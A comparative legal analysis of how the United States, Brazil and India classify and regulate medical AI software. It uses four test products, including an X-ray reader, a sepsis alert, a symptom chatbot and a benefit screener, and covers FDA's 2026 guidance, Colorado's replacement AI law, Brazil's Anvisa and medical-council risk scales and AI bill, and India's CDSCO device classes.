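*Clinical Decision Support and New Regulatory Frameworks for Medical Devices* (Van Laere, Muylle and Cornu, 2021) relays an argument by two legal scholars that the law, as worded, requires a maker only to intend its software to be reviewable, not to succeed in making it so. This matters for machine learning because a clinician may see every input and still not know how the model weighed them.

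Congress also limited the exclusion. Software that meets the criteria for class III remains a device even if it passes all four tests. The health secretary can bring a function back under device law by finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

Van Laere and colleagues compare the US and EU systems using software that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug interactions. In the United States, the software is exempt from device classification if it draws on reliable medical sources and explains its output. In the European Union, it is in class IIa or higher because it informs treatment, and if it uses AI, it is also high-risk under the AI Act.

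### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA published its first final guidance on clinical decision support software in September 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it added conditions without a clear legal basis. The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026.

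The main change concerns software that gives a single specific recommendation. Such software still fails the third test, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. For example, it does not intend to enforce them for a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will treat the same program as a device under active oversight if the prediction covers the next 24 hours.

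The FDA removed urgency from the third test, and on 29 January it reissued the guidance to delete two leftover references to it. Urgency still counts under the fourth test, as two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), confirm in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. An urgent alert therefore remains a device, although some readers took the new text to mean that urgency no longer matters.

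The new wellness guidance, released the same day as the decision support guidance, covers low-risk healthy-lifestyle products, which the FDA does not examine. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) notes that the policy now expressly includes wearable sensors that estimate measures such as blood pressure, oxygen levels and blood glucose. The sensors must not pierce the skin, and their makers must not present them as a way to diagnose or manage disease or as a substitute for an authorised device. Any values that look like clinical ones need validation.

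A wristband that reports blood pressure as part of a fitness summary can now qualify under the FDA's general wellness policy, but a glucose sensor with tiny needles cannot. The wristband may suggest seeing a health professional when a reading falls outside the wellness range, as long as it does not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. It would be a medical device if it warned about hypertension. The FDA adds that coverage by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or works.

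Lawyers disagree about how much the changes matter. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the decision support changes as incremental, whereas Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift in the FDA's approach to digital health. Cooley's description fits hospital software better, because most urgent or image-based tools are still devices, while wearables gained more from the changes.

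The FDA has also moved away from the Forum's grid. Van Laere and colleagues report that in a 2019 draft the agency planned to use the grid to decide which decision support software to police, concentrating on serious and critical conditions. The final guidance relies on the four tests and cites the grid only as further information. On 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on clinical evaluation of software, which it had adopted from the Forum. The reissued decision support guidance still links to the Forum's copy. Europe used the grid to interpret its classes, so a document meant to bring the two systems closer now has much more influence in Europe than in the United States.

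### The four test products

| Product | Status under device law | Likely route to market |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray reader | Device, probably class II | Substantial equivalence or De Novo |
| Sepsis alert | Device, probably class II | Substantial equivalence or De Novo |
| Symptom chatbot | Device, class unsettled | Possibly no review |
| Benefit screener | Not a device | None |

The X-ray reader fails the first test because it analyses images. In 2018 the FDA created a class II type for software that triages scans, after reviewing a program that flags suspected strokes and alerts a specialist. Makers have since used that type for programs that flag a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. A tuberculosis reader might fit it too, but tuberculosis is less urgent than a stroke or collapsed lung. If the FDA rejected the comparison, the maker would probably use the De Novo route and still end up in class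 II.

The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition and sets off an alarm. The sepsis alert closely matches this example, and it fails the third and fourth tests. It would also fail the first if it tracked hourly heart rates.

The symptom chatbot fails the third test because it advises patients. Armoundas and Singh (2026), in *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices*, note that, as in Europe, a disclaimer does not settle the question. But the FDA does not review every device. Under an older policy on mobile apps, it does not enforce its requirements against software that uses a checklist of symptoms to advise people when to see a doctor. The FDA might treat a chatbot that gives similar advice in free conversation the same way, or it might regard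 the chatbot as a new kind of device, which would start in class III. In Europe, the same chatbot is in class IIb and needs assessment by a notified body.

The benefit screener has no medical purpose, so the FDA does not regulate it. Congress also excluded software for administrative support of a health care facility from the definition of a device.

### Two sepsis models

The classification of sepsis alerts under US device law looks clear today, but hospitals were using sepsis software long before the FDA settled it. In April 2024 the FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo route. The software combines blood tests with hospital record data to estimate the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. The FDA put it in class II and created a new device type for software that helps predict or diagnose sepsis, so later makers have an authorised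 device to compare their products with.

Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, had already sold its own sepsis model to hospitals without FDA review, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2021. That year, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, testing the model on patients from outside its development. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, about 7%.

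At the alert threshold Wong and colleagues tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 cases, two-thirds of the total. It would give a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported between 76% and 83% in its documentation.

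The study covered one medical centre and an early version of the model, and Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. In 2022 Epic released a reworked version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. A further study from Michigan in 2024 tested the original model using only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and found that it did little better than in the earlier study. Scores from before clinicians suspected an infection were about as good as chance. Those results don't show how well the reworked version performs, and a model that each hospital trains separately is harder to judge from a single study.

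An FDA review might not have prevented the failures of Epic's sepsis model, because a model can pass its tests and still do badly in a new hospital. But a regulator would at least have seen Epic's accuracy figures before the model was sold. For several years the law was unclear enough that a company could treat such a model as exempt decision support. The FDA's 2022 guidance then listed sepsis alerts as devices, and the 2026 version still does.

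### The federal "high-impact" category

The nearest federal equivalent to an AI tier covers only the government's own use of AI. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum that requires federal agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. It replaced a memorandum from the previous administration and does not cover national security systems. OMB states that the memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public. It also does not cover how agencies regulate other people's AI, so it does not affect how the FDA reviews devices.

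According to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, a use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact. Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* lists the health care uses, including the medical functions of devices, patient diagnosis and risk assessment, and the allocation of care under public insurance.

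An agency with a high-impact system must train staff to oversee it, give affected people a way to appeal, and stop using the system if it doesn't comply, as Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains. Agencies can waive the minimum practices but must publicly report waivers and the reasons for them. They had 365 days to document compliance, according to Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, so the deadline passed in April 2026. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also requires them to report each high-impact use individually in their AI inventories.

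All four test products would probably be high-impact if a federal agency used them. But the label applies to the use, so a product does not carry it from one buyer to another. An X-ray reader would be high-impact in a federal veterans' hospital but have no AI category in a private hospital, even though the software and the risk to patients are the same.

Human review can also take a system out of the category. OPM, the government's personnel office, argues in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently checks the data and the reasoning before adopting it. In OPM's view, human oversight alone does not exempt a system, because the official's own review has to justify the decision. If agencies applied this reasoning to the benefit screener, an official who examined each application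 properly could take the screener out of the category. Under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, the same review would not change the screener's tier.

### Colorado's "high-risk" category

Colorado came closest to a European-style tier with its 2024 AI Act, which would have regulated "high-risk" AI in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and attempts to amend it failed in 2025. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to take effect, Polis signed a replacement. The 2024 Act will therefore never apply, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

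The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the high-risk category. From January 2027, it applies to automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about a person's access to things like education, work, insurance, health care and public benefits. Developers must tell the organisations that use their tools about intended uses, training data and known limitations. Those organisations must notify people that they use such a tool. If a decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the tool's role within 30 days, and the person can ask for a human to reconsider, as far as this is commercially reasonable.

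DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes the biggest loss from the old law, its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies, and the new act sets out how developers and users share fault. But a developer no longer has to look for bias before someone complains. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must usually give violators 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

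Colorado's law covers health care decisions, but its exemptions remove most of them. Its main duties do not apply to medical devices under FDA oversight, which exempts the X-ray reader and the sepsis alert. Except in employment decisions, they also do not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, such as most hospitals and insurers. The drug interaction checker, which Congress removed from device law, is therefore also exempt from the main duties when a hospital uses it. The hospital only has to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

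The symptom chatbot probably falls outside the law too, because the patient makes the decision. The benefit screener appears to be the kind of software the law targets, since it scores people for a public service. But Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, is also a covered organisation under HIPAA, so a Medicaid screener could be exempt while the same software for housing benefits would not be.

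Federal politicians have tried to stop states from writing such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules, which the Senate removed in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's law and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal Colorado's law, and the state's legislators went ahead with the replacement five months later. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI was still pending at the time, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that it could delay the new law.

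### For and against

Supporters of the American approach can point out that the maker of the X-ray reader deals with one regulator and one file, while a European maker must satisfy two laws. The FDA can also write controls for one type of software without amending a general law, as it did for sepsis software in 2024, and can move a type to another class when it learns more. European legislators would have to amend Rule 11, which covers nearly all medical software, to make similar changes.

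The same flexibility makes the rules less predictable. The FDA issued both January guidances without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. A later commissioner could reverse the guidances just as quickly. When the FDA declines to enforce the law, the product is still legally a device, so a foreign regulator may not be able to tell whether anyone checked it.

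Critics can also argue that substantial equivalence is a weak test for AI because it compares a new program with an older one that may have been tested on different patients or may not have been very good. The FDA's special controls can make up for this by requiring clinical data, but only for device types where the agency has written them.

The strongest argument for a general tier is that no regulator reviews some products, such as the benefit screener. The agency and the state determine whether anyone has to explain a refusal to the applicant. Epic's sepsis model is weaker evidence. The FDA now treats sepsis alerts as devices, so existing law covers them, and the delay in applying it came from unclear rules and a lack of enforcement. A new tier would also need clear rules and enforcement.

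## Brazil's three risk scales for the same medical software

American law has device classes but no general AI risk tier. In Brazil, medical software that uses AI already gets a class from the health regulator and a risk level from the hospital that uses it, and a bill in the Brazilian Congress would add a third label. The three scales share some words but give them different meanings.

| | Health regulator (Anvisa) | Federal Council of Medicine | AI bill |
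|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | I, II, III, IV | Low, medium, high, unacceptable | Excessive, high |
| Who assigns the level | The maker, with Anvisa settling doubts | The medical institution that develops or uses the system | The developer or operator, subject to correction by regulators |
| Main criterion | The stated purpose and the harm a wrong decision could do | Impact on health and rights, and whether people can catch errors | Lists of uses |
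| When | Before sale | Before use, with later reviews | Before sale or use |
| Legal force | In force since March 2023 | In force since late August 2026 | Not yet law |

### Anvisa's classes

Anvisa, the national health surveillance agency, regulates medical devices. Its *Resolução da Diretoria Colegiada* (2022), usually cited as RDC 751, sorts them into class I (low risk), class II (medium), class III (high) and class IV (maximum). The maker classifies its own product under these rules, and Anvisa decides in case of doubt.

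Makers of class I and II devices only have to notify Anvisa, which normally processes the notification within 30 days. Anvisa does no technical review before the product goes on sale, but it can inspect the paperwork at any time afterwards. The company keeps the technical file. Class III and IV devices need registration, for which Anvisa assesses the file and the factory needs a certificate of good manufacturing practice. A registration lasts ten years and is renewable. Under both procedures, nobody may sell a device until Anvisa has published its number.

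Brazil's software rule matches the European one clause by clause, and both are numbered 11. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, or that monitors processes in the body, starts in class II and moves up under the same conditions as in Europe. Any other medical software is in class I. Brazil numbers Europe's classes IIa, IIb and III as II, III and IV, so class III is the highest class in Europe but the second-highest in Brazil.

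The classification rules are nearly the same here, but the two systems attach different duties to the matching classes. In Europe, a notified body must assess software from class IIa upwards. In the equivalent Brazilian class, II, no outside body has to examine the product before it goes on sale. An app that helps treat a minor skin complaint would therefore need an outside assessment in Europe but only a form in Brazil, even though both regulators classify it under the same wording.

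The two systems also define intended purpose differently. The European definition draws on the label, the instructions, and advertising and sales material. RDC 751 defines it as the use the maker declares in its clinical evaluation. A company that made modest claims for its chatbot in that evaluation but bold ones on its website would have a better argument for a low class in Brazil than in Europe. It would still break another Anvisa rule, which requires advertising to agree strictly with what the company filed.

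### The separate rules for software

Anvisa's *Resolução de Diretoria Colegiada* (2022) on software, cited as RDC 657, covers programs that are medical devices in their own right. It excludes wellness software, programs that only handle a health service's administration and finances, and programs that process demographic or epidemiological data with no clinical purpose. It uses the risk classes from general device law. It took effect in July 2022, eight months before RDC 751, and still cites the resolution that RDC 751 repealed. Because it also refers to "later regulations", the classes in RDC 751 now apply.

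The file for class III and IV software must cover architecture, cybersecurity, testing, risk management and known remaining faults. The maker must also describe the algorithms and give the clinical or scientific basis for their suggestions. RDC 657 does not mention AI, and none of these requirements specifically concerns training data or differences in accuracy between patient groups. Anvisa is now revising the resolution.

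Brazil regulates software that hospitals write for themselves more strictly than Europe does. A health service may use its own class I or II program without notifying Anvisa, provided the program does not interfere with a regulated device. It must keep full validation records for at least ten years after retiring the software, and it may not sell the program or give it away. Because the exemption covers only classes I and II, a hospital's own sepsis alert in class III would need registration just like a commercial one. In Europe, the hospital's own version needs no notified body review and falls outside the high-risk tier.

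A risk class protects patients only if manufacturers wait for the regulator. Ribeiro (2026), in *Empresas driblam Anvisa e vendem software de IA para hospitais*, reported on 27 November that MPS Cloud had applied in September to register TurboMR and was already selling it while Anvisa's review continued. The headline refers to "companies" in the plural, but one news report cannot show how common the practice is. It is still a reason to be cautious about treating a Brazilian class as proof that somebody has checked the product.

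### The medical council's levels

The Federal Council of Medicine (CFM) sets the ethical rules for Brazilian doctors, and regional councils enforce them. Resolution 2.454, published on 27 February 2026, requires every medical institution, public or private, that develops or uses AI to work out the system's risk level before putting it to use (CFM, 2026). The institution must consider the possible effect on patients' health and fundamental rights, how critical the setting is, how complex and independent the model is, how much people intervene in the result, and how much sensitive data it uses. It must consider potential uses as well as the intended one. The rules also apply to AI that was already in use when they took effect.

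Low-risk systems have little or no potential to harm patients and do not directly influence individual diagnosis or treatment. CFM's examples include appointment booking, hospital stock control and chatbots that give general health information without personal clinical advice. Medium-risk systems support important decisions but do not carry them out, so a professional can notice and correct an error before it causes harm. High-risk systems could cause serious physical, psychological or moral harm to individuals, or significantly affect public health. They directly influence critical medical decisions, or act automatically with real clinical consequences.

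Institutions must review low-risk systems periodically and monitor the performance and bias of medium-risk ones at suitable intervals. High-risk systems need the most rigorous validation, regular audits and continuous monitoring. If a system becomes more independent or moves to a more sensitive setting, the institution may have to raise its risk level. The institution must also tell users what the level is.

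CFM did not define the "unacceptable" risk level. The article that lists the four levels refers to an annex for their definitions, but the annex defines only low, medium and high. Presumably a hospital must not use an unacceptable system, but the resolution gives no criteria for identifying one. Another passage requires hospitals to discontinue a system if they cannot remove its serious bias, and cites a paragraph of Article 10 that does not exist. These look like drafting mistakes. Until CFM corrects them, each hospital has to decide for itself which systems are unacceptable.

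The resolution does not name Anvisa or its classes. Its closest references are provisions that allow doctors to refuse systems without the relevant regulatory certification and forbid them to use systems that break the regulations in force. It therefore matters to doctors whether software is properly registered or notified, but a class III registration does not affect the risk level the hospital gives it. Doctors who knowingly used an AI product without a required registration could face ethics proceedings as well as any action by Anvisa.

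### How radiologists apply the levels

The two schemes overlap mostly in radiology. In its response, *Nota Oficial* (2026), the Brazilian College of Radiology (CBR) estimates that more than 70% of the AI tools with Anvisa-approved clinical uses belong to diagnostic imaging. The college rated the great majority of radiology's diagnostic support tools, including models that interpret images, as medium risk because they do not carry out decisions and the radiologist can correct their mistakes. It rated speech recognition for dictating reports as low risk.

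Under Rule 11, a program that helps detect a dangerous disease on a scan will often be in class III, which Anvisa calls "high risk". A hospital can truthfully tell its radiologists that the same program is "medium risk" on CFM's scale. Both labels can be correct because Anvisa considers how bad the consequences of a wrong decision could be, while CFM also considers whether someone is likely to stop the wrong decision first.

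The medium level rests on the assumption that the doctor will catch the software's errors. That is reasonable when a radiologist reads every image and the software offers a second opinion. The assumption is much weaker when the software selects which images a doctor sees, because nobody reviews the rest. Hurried clinicians also rely more on automated suggestions, which is why the FDA counts urgency against decision support software in the United States. The college expects radiologists to be critical of AI output and rules out automatic approval of reports without human supervision. But it represents the people who would have to carry out the heavier audits, and its general statement about radiology tools does not replace an assessment of how a particular clinic works.

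CFM's risk level depends on how the software is used, so two institutions can legitimately give the same software different levels. A teaching hospital where radiologists read every chest X-ray might call its X-ray software medium-risk, while a remote clinic that sends only flagged images to a specialist should probably call the same software high-risk. No fixed table could therefore convert Anvisa's class into CFM's level for both.

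The two sets of rules can also conflict for a hospital. CFM tells institutions to prefer AI products that they can adapt and train further on local data. Under Anvisa's software resolution, a change that significantly affects a program's clinical performance needs a new filing. A hospital that retrained a registered X-ray reader on its own patients would be following CFM's advice, but it might then be using a version that Anvisa had never assessed. Local retraining may well make the reader more accurate, so a filing route quick enough for hospitals to use would be sensible, but neither resolution provides one designed for this case.

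### Whether the council can bind hospitals

The legal objection to CFM's scale is that the resolution binds more than doctors. CFM issued the resolution under a 1957 law that gives it authority over medical ethics and the practice of medicine, but the resolution also covers research and development and places duties on public and private institutions. A hospital could argue that only Congress can create such duties, and a software company could add that Anvisa is responsible for the safety of medical products.

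In May 2024 Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes suspended a CFM resolution that barred doctors from a procedure used in later legal abortions after rape, because he found signs that the council had exceeded its regulatory power. The case shows that judges can suspend a resolution they think goes beyond the underlying law, but it concerned access to a lawful treatment, so it does not settle whether CFM may require hospitals to grade their software.

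CFM could reasonably reply that a Brazilian hospital must have a doctor as its technical director, and that the resolution makes this director responsible for overseeing the use of AI. Regional councils can hold the director accountable even if they have no authority over the hospital's owners. The only penalties the resolution specifies are ethical sanctions against doctors, which fits this narrower reading. If judges accepted it, the risk levels would still bind the doctors in charge as a professional duty, but software makers could largely ignore them.

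Whether a risk scale applies to companies matters most for products that patients use directly. CFM's definition of an outside user includes members of the public with a consumer health app, but the duty to assign a risk level falls on medical institutions. If a technology company sells a symptom chatbot directly to the public, no medical institution is involved, so nobody has to assign it a risk level under CFM's rule.

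### The AI bill

Bill 2338/2023, proposed by Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, would create a general AI law. The Senate approved a revised version on 10 December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, 2024). Vilela, writing in a Brasília newspaper, described four levels of risk in the bill: excessive, high, medium and low. The Senate's text lists uses for only the top two. It would ban systems of excessive risk and place extra duties on high-risk systems. Other systems would face lighter general rules.

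A developer, distributor or operator could make a preliminary assessment of its system's risk, and regulators could reclassify the system. High-risk systems would need documentation, tests, measures against bias, human oversight and an assessment of their impact on people's rights. People affected by a high-risk system's decisions could ask for an explanation and a human review. Fines could reach 50 million reais, or 2% of a company's turnover, for each violation. The data protection authority would coordinate enforcement, and regulators such as Anvisa would be responsible for their own sectors.

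The bans resemble the European ones but differ in several places:

| Practice | Brazil's bill, as the Senate passed it | EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people in ways that cause harm | Banned | Banned if the harm is significant |
| Exploiting people's vulnerabilities | Banned for any vulnerability | Banned for age, disability, and social or economic situation |
| Scoring people on social behaviour | Banned for public authorities | Banned for public and private bodies |
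| Predicting who will commit a crime | Banned if based on personality, traits or past behaviour | Banned if based only on profiling or personality |
| Producing child sexual abuse material | Banned | No separate entry |
| Autonomous weapons | Banned | Outside the Act, which excludes military uses |
| Live biometric identification in public places | Banned with exceptions, including the pursuit of fugitives | Banned for police, with narrower exceptions |
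| Building face databases by mass scraping | No entry | Banned |
| Reading emotions at work or school | High-risk, not banned | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people by race or beliefs from biometric data | No entry | Banned |

Brazil's list of banned uses adds weapons and sexual abuse of children, which the European Act left to other laws in 2024. The European bans it omits nearly all concern biometrics. For the benefit screener, the most relevant difference is social scoring. Brazil's ban applies only to the state, so a private health insurer that scored applicants on unrelated social behaviour could fall under the European ban but not the Brazilian one.

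The high-risk lists have more in common. Both cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential public services, emergency calls, the courts, policing and border control. The main differences are these:

| Use | Brazil's bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Help with diagnosis and medical procedures | Listed, if there is a relevant risk to people's physical or mental integrity | Not listed, because the tier follows the device class |
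| Driverless vehicles in public places | Listed | Not listed, because vehicle law covers them |
| Credit scoring | Not listed | Listed |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Not listed separately, though the medical entry may cover it | Listed |

Brazil would put medical AI directly on the list, so its tier would not depend on Anvisa's class. A maker could not work out the tier from its registration and would have to judge whether the risk to patients was "relevant". Anvisa, as the sector's regulator, could later define "relevant" as class III and above, which would tie the tier to the device class, as in Europe. If it drew the line at class II, the AI law would impose duties on products whose files Anvisa had never reviewed.

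### What civil society groups want changed

Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of Brazilian digital rights organisations, compared the bill's wording on risk with its own proposed text. It explained that uses can be added to the banned list but not removed, so a later government could not quietly allow banned uses again. The European Commission, by contrast, can remove entries from Annex III under certain conditions.

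The coalition also wanted changes to the article on preliminary assessment. It worried that large groups might leave high-risk systems to small companies with lighter duties and buy those companies afterwards. The worry is relevant to medicine because Brazilian hospital software may well come from start-ups. Supporters of start-ups could answer that full duties from the first day would stop some useful products from being built. One compromise would be to exempt small firms from some paperwork but apply the full duties as soon as a larger company takes over.

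Digital rights groups have campaigned for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places because they think police would use the bill's exceptions routinely. They also objected when senators removed social media recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list to reach an agreement. Neither dispute affects the X-ray reader or the sepsis alert, but they show that the lists resulted partly from bargaining, so a missing entry is weak evidence that legislators thought a use was safe.

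### Where the bill stands

The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025, according to the official record of the Senado Federal. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an early vote because the text was still being prepared and first needed talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The deputy in charge of the text, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). In July the vote was postponed until after the October elections, which Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described as a legal limbo for companies.

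On 1 October, three days before the first round of the election, the Chamber was still discussing the AI bill, which had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The Chamber does not appear to have voted on it since. Correio do Povo's *Câmara rejeita destaques e conclui votação de PL dos mercados digitais* (2026) reports that the Chamber finished voting on a separate bill about digital markets in early December, so the technology rules that reached the Senate that week were not the AI law.

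The bill should survive the end of the parliamentary term. The Chamber shelves many unfinished proposals when a term ends, but its rules exempt those that came from the Senate. If deputies change the text, it must go back to the Senate, which can accept or reject their changes. That is probably why Motta wanted an agreement first. The lists above could still change, so makers of medical software would be unwise to build a compliance programme around them yet.

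### The four test products on three scales

| Product | Anvisa's class | Medical council's level | AI bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reader | III, possibly II or IV | Medium, or high if nobody reviews unflagged images | High |
| Sepsis alert | III | Medium or high | High |
| Symptom chatbot | III | High if a hospital offers it, otherwise none | Probably high |
| Benefit screener | None | Unclear if a hospital runs it, otherwise none | High |

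The classes in the table assume that Anvisa reads Rule 11 as European guidance does, using the Forum's grid. This is plausible because Brazil belongs to the Forum, but RDC 751 does not require it. A literal reading would put the X-ray reader and the sepsis alert in class IV. The maker has to register them under either reading, and the choice would mostly affect how much evidence Anvisa wanted.

A dispute in the other direction would matter far more. If assessors considered tuberculosis a serious condition rather than a critical one, the X-ray reader would fall from class III to class II in Brazil, and the regulator would no longer review it before sale. In Europe the same disagreement would move the reader from IIb to IIa, but a notified body would still assess it. The Brazilian review therefore depends on a judgment about how quickly and how often tuberculosis kills, and the maker is the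 first to make that judgment.

The sepsis alert is hard to classify under the medical council's (CFM's) definitions. It fits the medium level because ward staff examine the patient before anyone acts. But it also fits CFM's description of high risk, because it influences a critical decision about a patient who may be dying. A hospital that looked only at false alarms would choose medium, because staff can dismiss them. Missed cases are a better reason for choosing high, because when the alert misses a case, no warning prompts anyone to correct the error.

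The symptom chatbot is the clearest case for a high level, since it gives patients personal advice without a clinician's involvement. CFM also forbids doctors from letting AI communicate diagnoses or treatment decisions without human mediation. A hospital could argue that "see a doctor today" is neither, but a chatbot that also explained what was probably wrong would break this rule. A company selling the same chatbot to the public would need to register it with Anvisa as class III, but would have no CFM risk level to report.

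Anvisa does not regulate the benefit screener, because the software has no medical purpose. The medical council's scale covers it only if a medical institution runs it, and even then the definitions fit badly. Administrative software is normally low-risk, on the assumption that its failures cause delay or inconvenience at worst, but wrongly refusing a sick person a health service is clearly worse. If a social security office runs the screener, only the AI bill would cover it, under the entry on access to essential services. Until Congress passes the bill, Brazil has no risk level for the screener in that case, although other laws on discrimination and personal data still apply.

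The two scales in force can also rank products in opposite orders, which is the most serious problem for a mapping. Suppose a hospital offers a chatbot that coaches teenagers through mild anxiety. Anvisa might accept class II because the condition is mild. The hospital might well rate it high-risk because the users are vulnerable, the possible harm is psychological and no professional checks each reply. The same hospital would rate the class III X-ray reader medium-risk if a radiologist read every image. A foreign regulator that used either scale to measure danger would rank the two products in the opposite order to the other scale.

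The duties differ as much as the labels. Anvisa uses registration to check the maker before sale, while the medical council's risk level determines what the hospital must do afterwards, such as monitoring results for different groups of patients. For a class II product, the hospital may be the first party other than the maker to examine how well the software works. Large teaching hospitals probably have the staff to do this, but a small clinic with one technical director may have to rely on the maker's claims.

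## India's four device classes and its voluntary AI guidelines

India has only one compulsory risk scale, the device classes in the Medical Devices Rules 2017, whereas Brazilian hospitals may have to apply two official scales to one program. The Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), the national drug regulator, runs the Indian scheme. Its authority over software became explicit in February 2020, when the government brought medical devices, including software, within the legal definition of a "drug", as Conventus Law explains. The government published guidelines for AI in general in November 2025, but they are voluntary and contain no risk tiers.

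### Classes A to D

The First Schedule to the Rules contains the parameters for classifying devices, and CDSCO's *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026) explains how they apply to software. CDSCO first determines the intended use from labels, instructions, websites and promotional material. If several rules fit, the strictest applies, as GHTF recommended. Software that drives a physical device has the same class as the device, so a program that runs a ventilator is in class C, like the ventilator.

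| Class | Risk | Software made in India | Imported software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Registration, or a state licence if it measures something | Registration, or a CDSCO licence if it measures something |
| B | Low to moderate | State licence | CDSCO licence |
| C | Moderate to high | CDSCO licence | CDSCO licence |
| D | High | CDSCO licence | CDSCO licence |

An Indian company deals with a state authority for a class B device and with the national regulator, CDSCO, for class C. A foreign company's importer deals with CDSCO for both. Different officials may therefore examine two equivalent class B programs, one Indian and one imported, and a regulator abroad can't tell from the class letter alone who checked the product.

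Makers and importers in India cannot declare a device's risk class themselves, though India Briefing says they can in many other countries. In Brazil, the maker classifies the product first and Anvisa settles any doubts. Indian makers still use some judgment, because CDSCO lets them use the class of a listed product with a similar intended use. CDSCO confirms the class when it reviews the product's details.

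### The list of 60 software types

CDSCO's *Classification of Medical Devices Pertaining to Software* gives an intended use and a class for each of 60 types of software. It dates from 13 September 2021, according to The Health Master's *Classifications of Medical Devices*, and CDSCO can revise it at any time. Two types are in class A, 29 in class B, 29 in class C and none in class D. Software that analyses stored glucose readings is in class A, home software that looks for irregular heart rhythms is in class B, and a calculator that recommends insulin pump settings is in class C. Software for laboratory tests has a separate list, which CDSCO updated in October 2023, according to Legality Simplified.

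India seems to have taken the descriptions in some entries from the FDA's device types and then assigned its own classes. One entry describes an eye-movement test for brain injury as "a prescription device", which is an American legal category.

APACMed, a medical technology industry body, describes India's classification as in harmony with the Forum's approach in its *India Market Card Digital Technologies Dashboard Database* (2024), but some entries in the classification don't fit the Forum's grid. For example, software that marks possible nodules on a chest scan for a radiologist is in class B. A nodule may be lung cancer, and the grid puts software that aids the diagnosis of a life-threatening disease in category III, the equivalent of class C. Software that screens eye images for diabetic retinopathy is in class C, which fits the grid.

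If no entry fits, the maker can apply for a class online. The application system opened on 27 November 2025 and covers all devices except laboratory tests (Roy, *CDSCO Launches Online Risk Classification Module for Non-IVD Medical Devices*, 2025).

A new kind of product also faces extra requirements, whatever its class. The maker must normally compare its program with a predicate, an earlier device with a similar use that CDSCO has approved for the Indian market. Software without a predicate counts as investigational, and its maker needs CDSCO's permission for a clinical study, and then permission to make or import the product, before it can get a licence. This doesn't raise the product's class, whereas in the United States a new kind of device automatically starts in class III. A program sold for years in America may still be new in India, because a predicate must have Indian approval.

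CDSCO can waive the study if it is satisfied with the existing safety and performance data. One condition is that there is no evidence, or even theoretical possibility, that the software would perform differently in the Indian population. A maker of AI software trained abroad would find this hard to show, because a model's accuracy often changes with different patients and scanners.

### CDSCO's software guidance, now final

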